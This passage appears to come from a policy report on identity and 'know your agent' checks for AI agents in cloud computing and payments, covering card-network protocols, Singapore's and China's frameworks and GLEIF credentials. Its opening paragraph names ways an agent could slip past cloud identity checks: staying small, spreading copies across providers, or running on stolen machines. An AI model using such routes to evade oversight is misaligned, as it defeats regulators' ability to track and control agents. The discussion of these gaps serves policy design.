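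This check would work best against large operations. A thousand agents on one cloud account would use enough computing power to stand out, but a single agent earning $200 a week would look like any small customer. An agent could also divide its copies among several cloud companies, which would then have to share information to see the total. The check would miss agents running on stolen or privately owned machines.

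Identifying customers also raises fewer privacy concerns than monitoring what they do. A name and a payment card reveal fairly little, but the details of how someone uses a server could expose trade secrets or private messages. Chan and colleagues note that a handful of companies dominate the cloud market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. A rule could reduce the intrusion by applying only above a certain amount of computing power, but it would then exempt small agents, as would requiring IDs only for large payments.

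### What companies and regulators have built

Card companies have made the most progress with identification. American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* says that Visa's protocol for shops relies on digital signatures and that Mastercard's Agent Pay links an agent to a particular cardholder. It also says that FIS, which supplies technology to banks, has launched a service that lets card issuers use information about the agent alongside the card details. Users of Ethereum have developed a separate standard called ERC-8004. Munday says these approaches are inconsistent with one another and asks whether a central body should require agents to have IDs.

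In July 2026 Singapore's central bank published a framework, developed with eight financial companies, under which banks would check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before it made a payment or trade, as PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports. The framework is not regulatory guidance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). In August, China's state-backed payment association issued industry guidelines with a "know your agent" mechanism, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026).

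A more international system is still at the design stage. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees identity codes used worldwide for companies and other organisations. Its *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes credentials that would let an agent prove who it is, which organisation it belongs to and what that organisation has allowed it to do. Because the codes already work across borders, countries might find it easier to agree on this system than on a new register.

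It is unclear how well any of these systems will work. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether identity systems for agents would be effective or practical at scale. The DeepMind proposals are further from use, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed.

Munday asks whether new payment systems should have agents' identities built in from the start or added later. The 12-year delay in completing the share-trading audit trail is a reason to build them in from the start.
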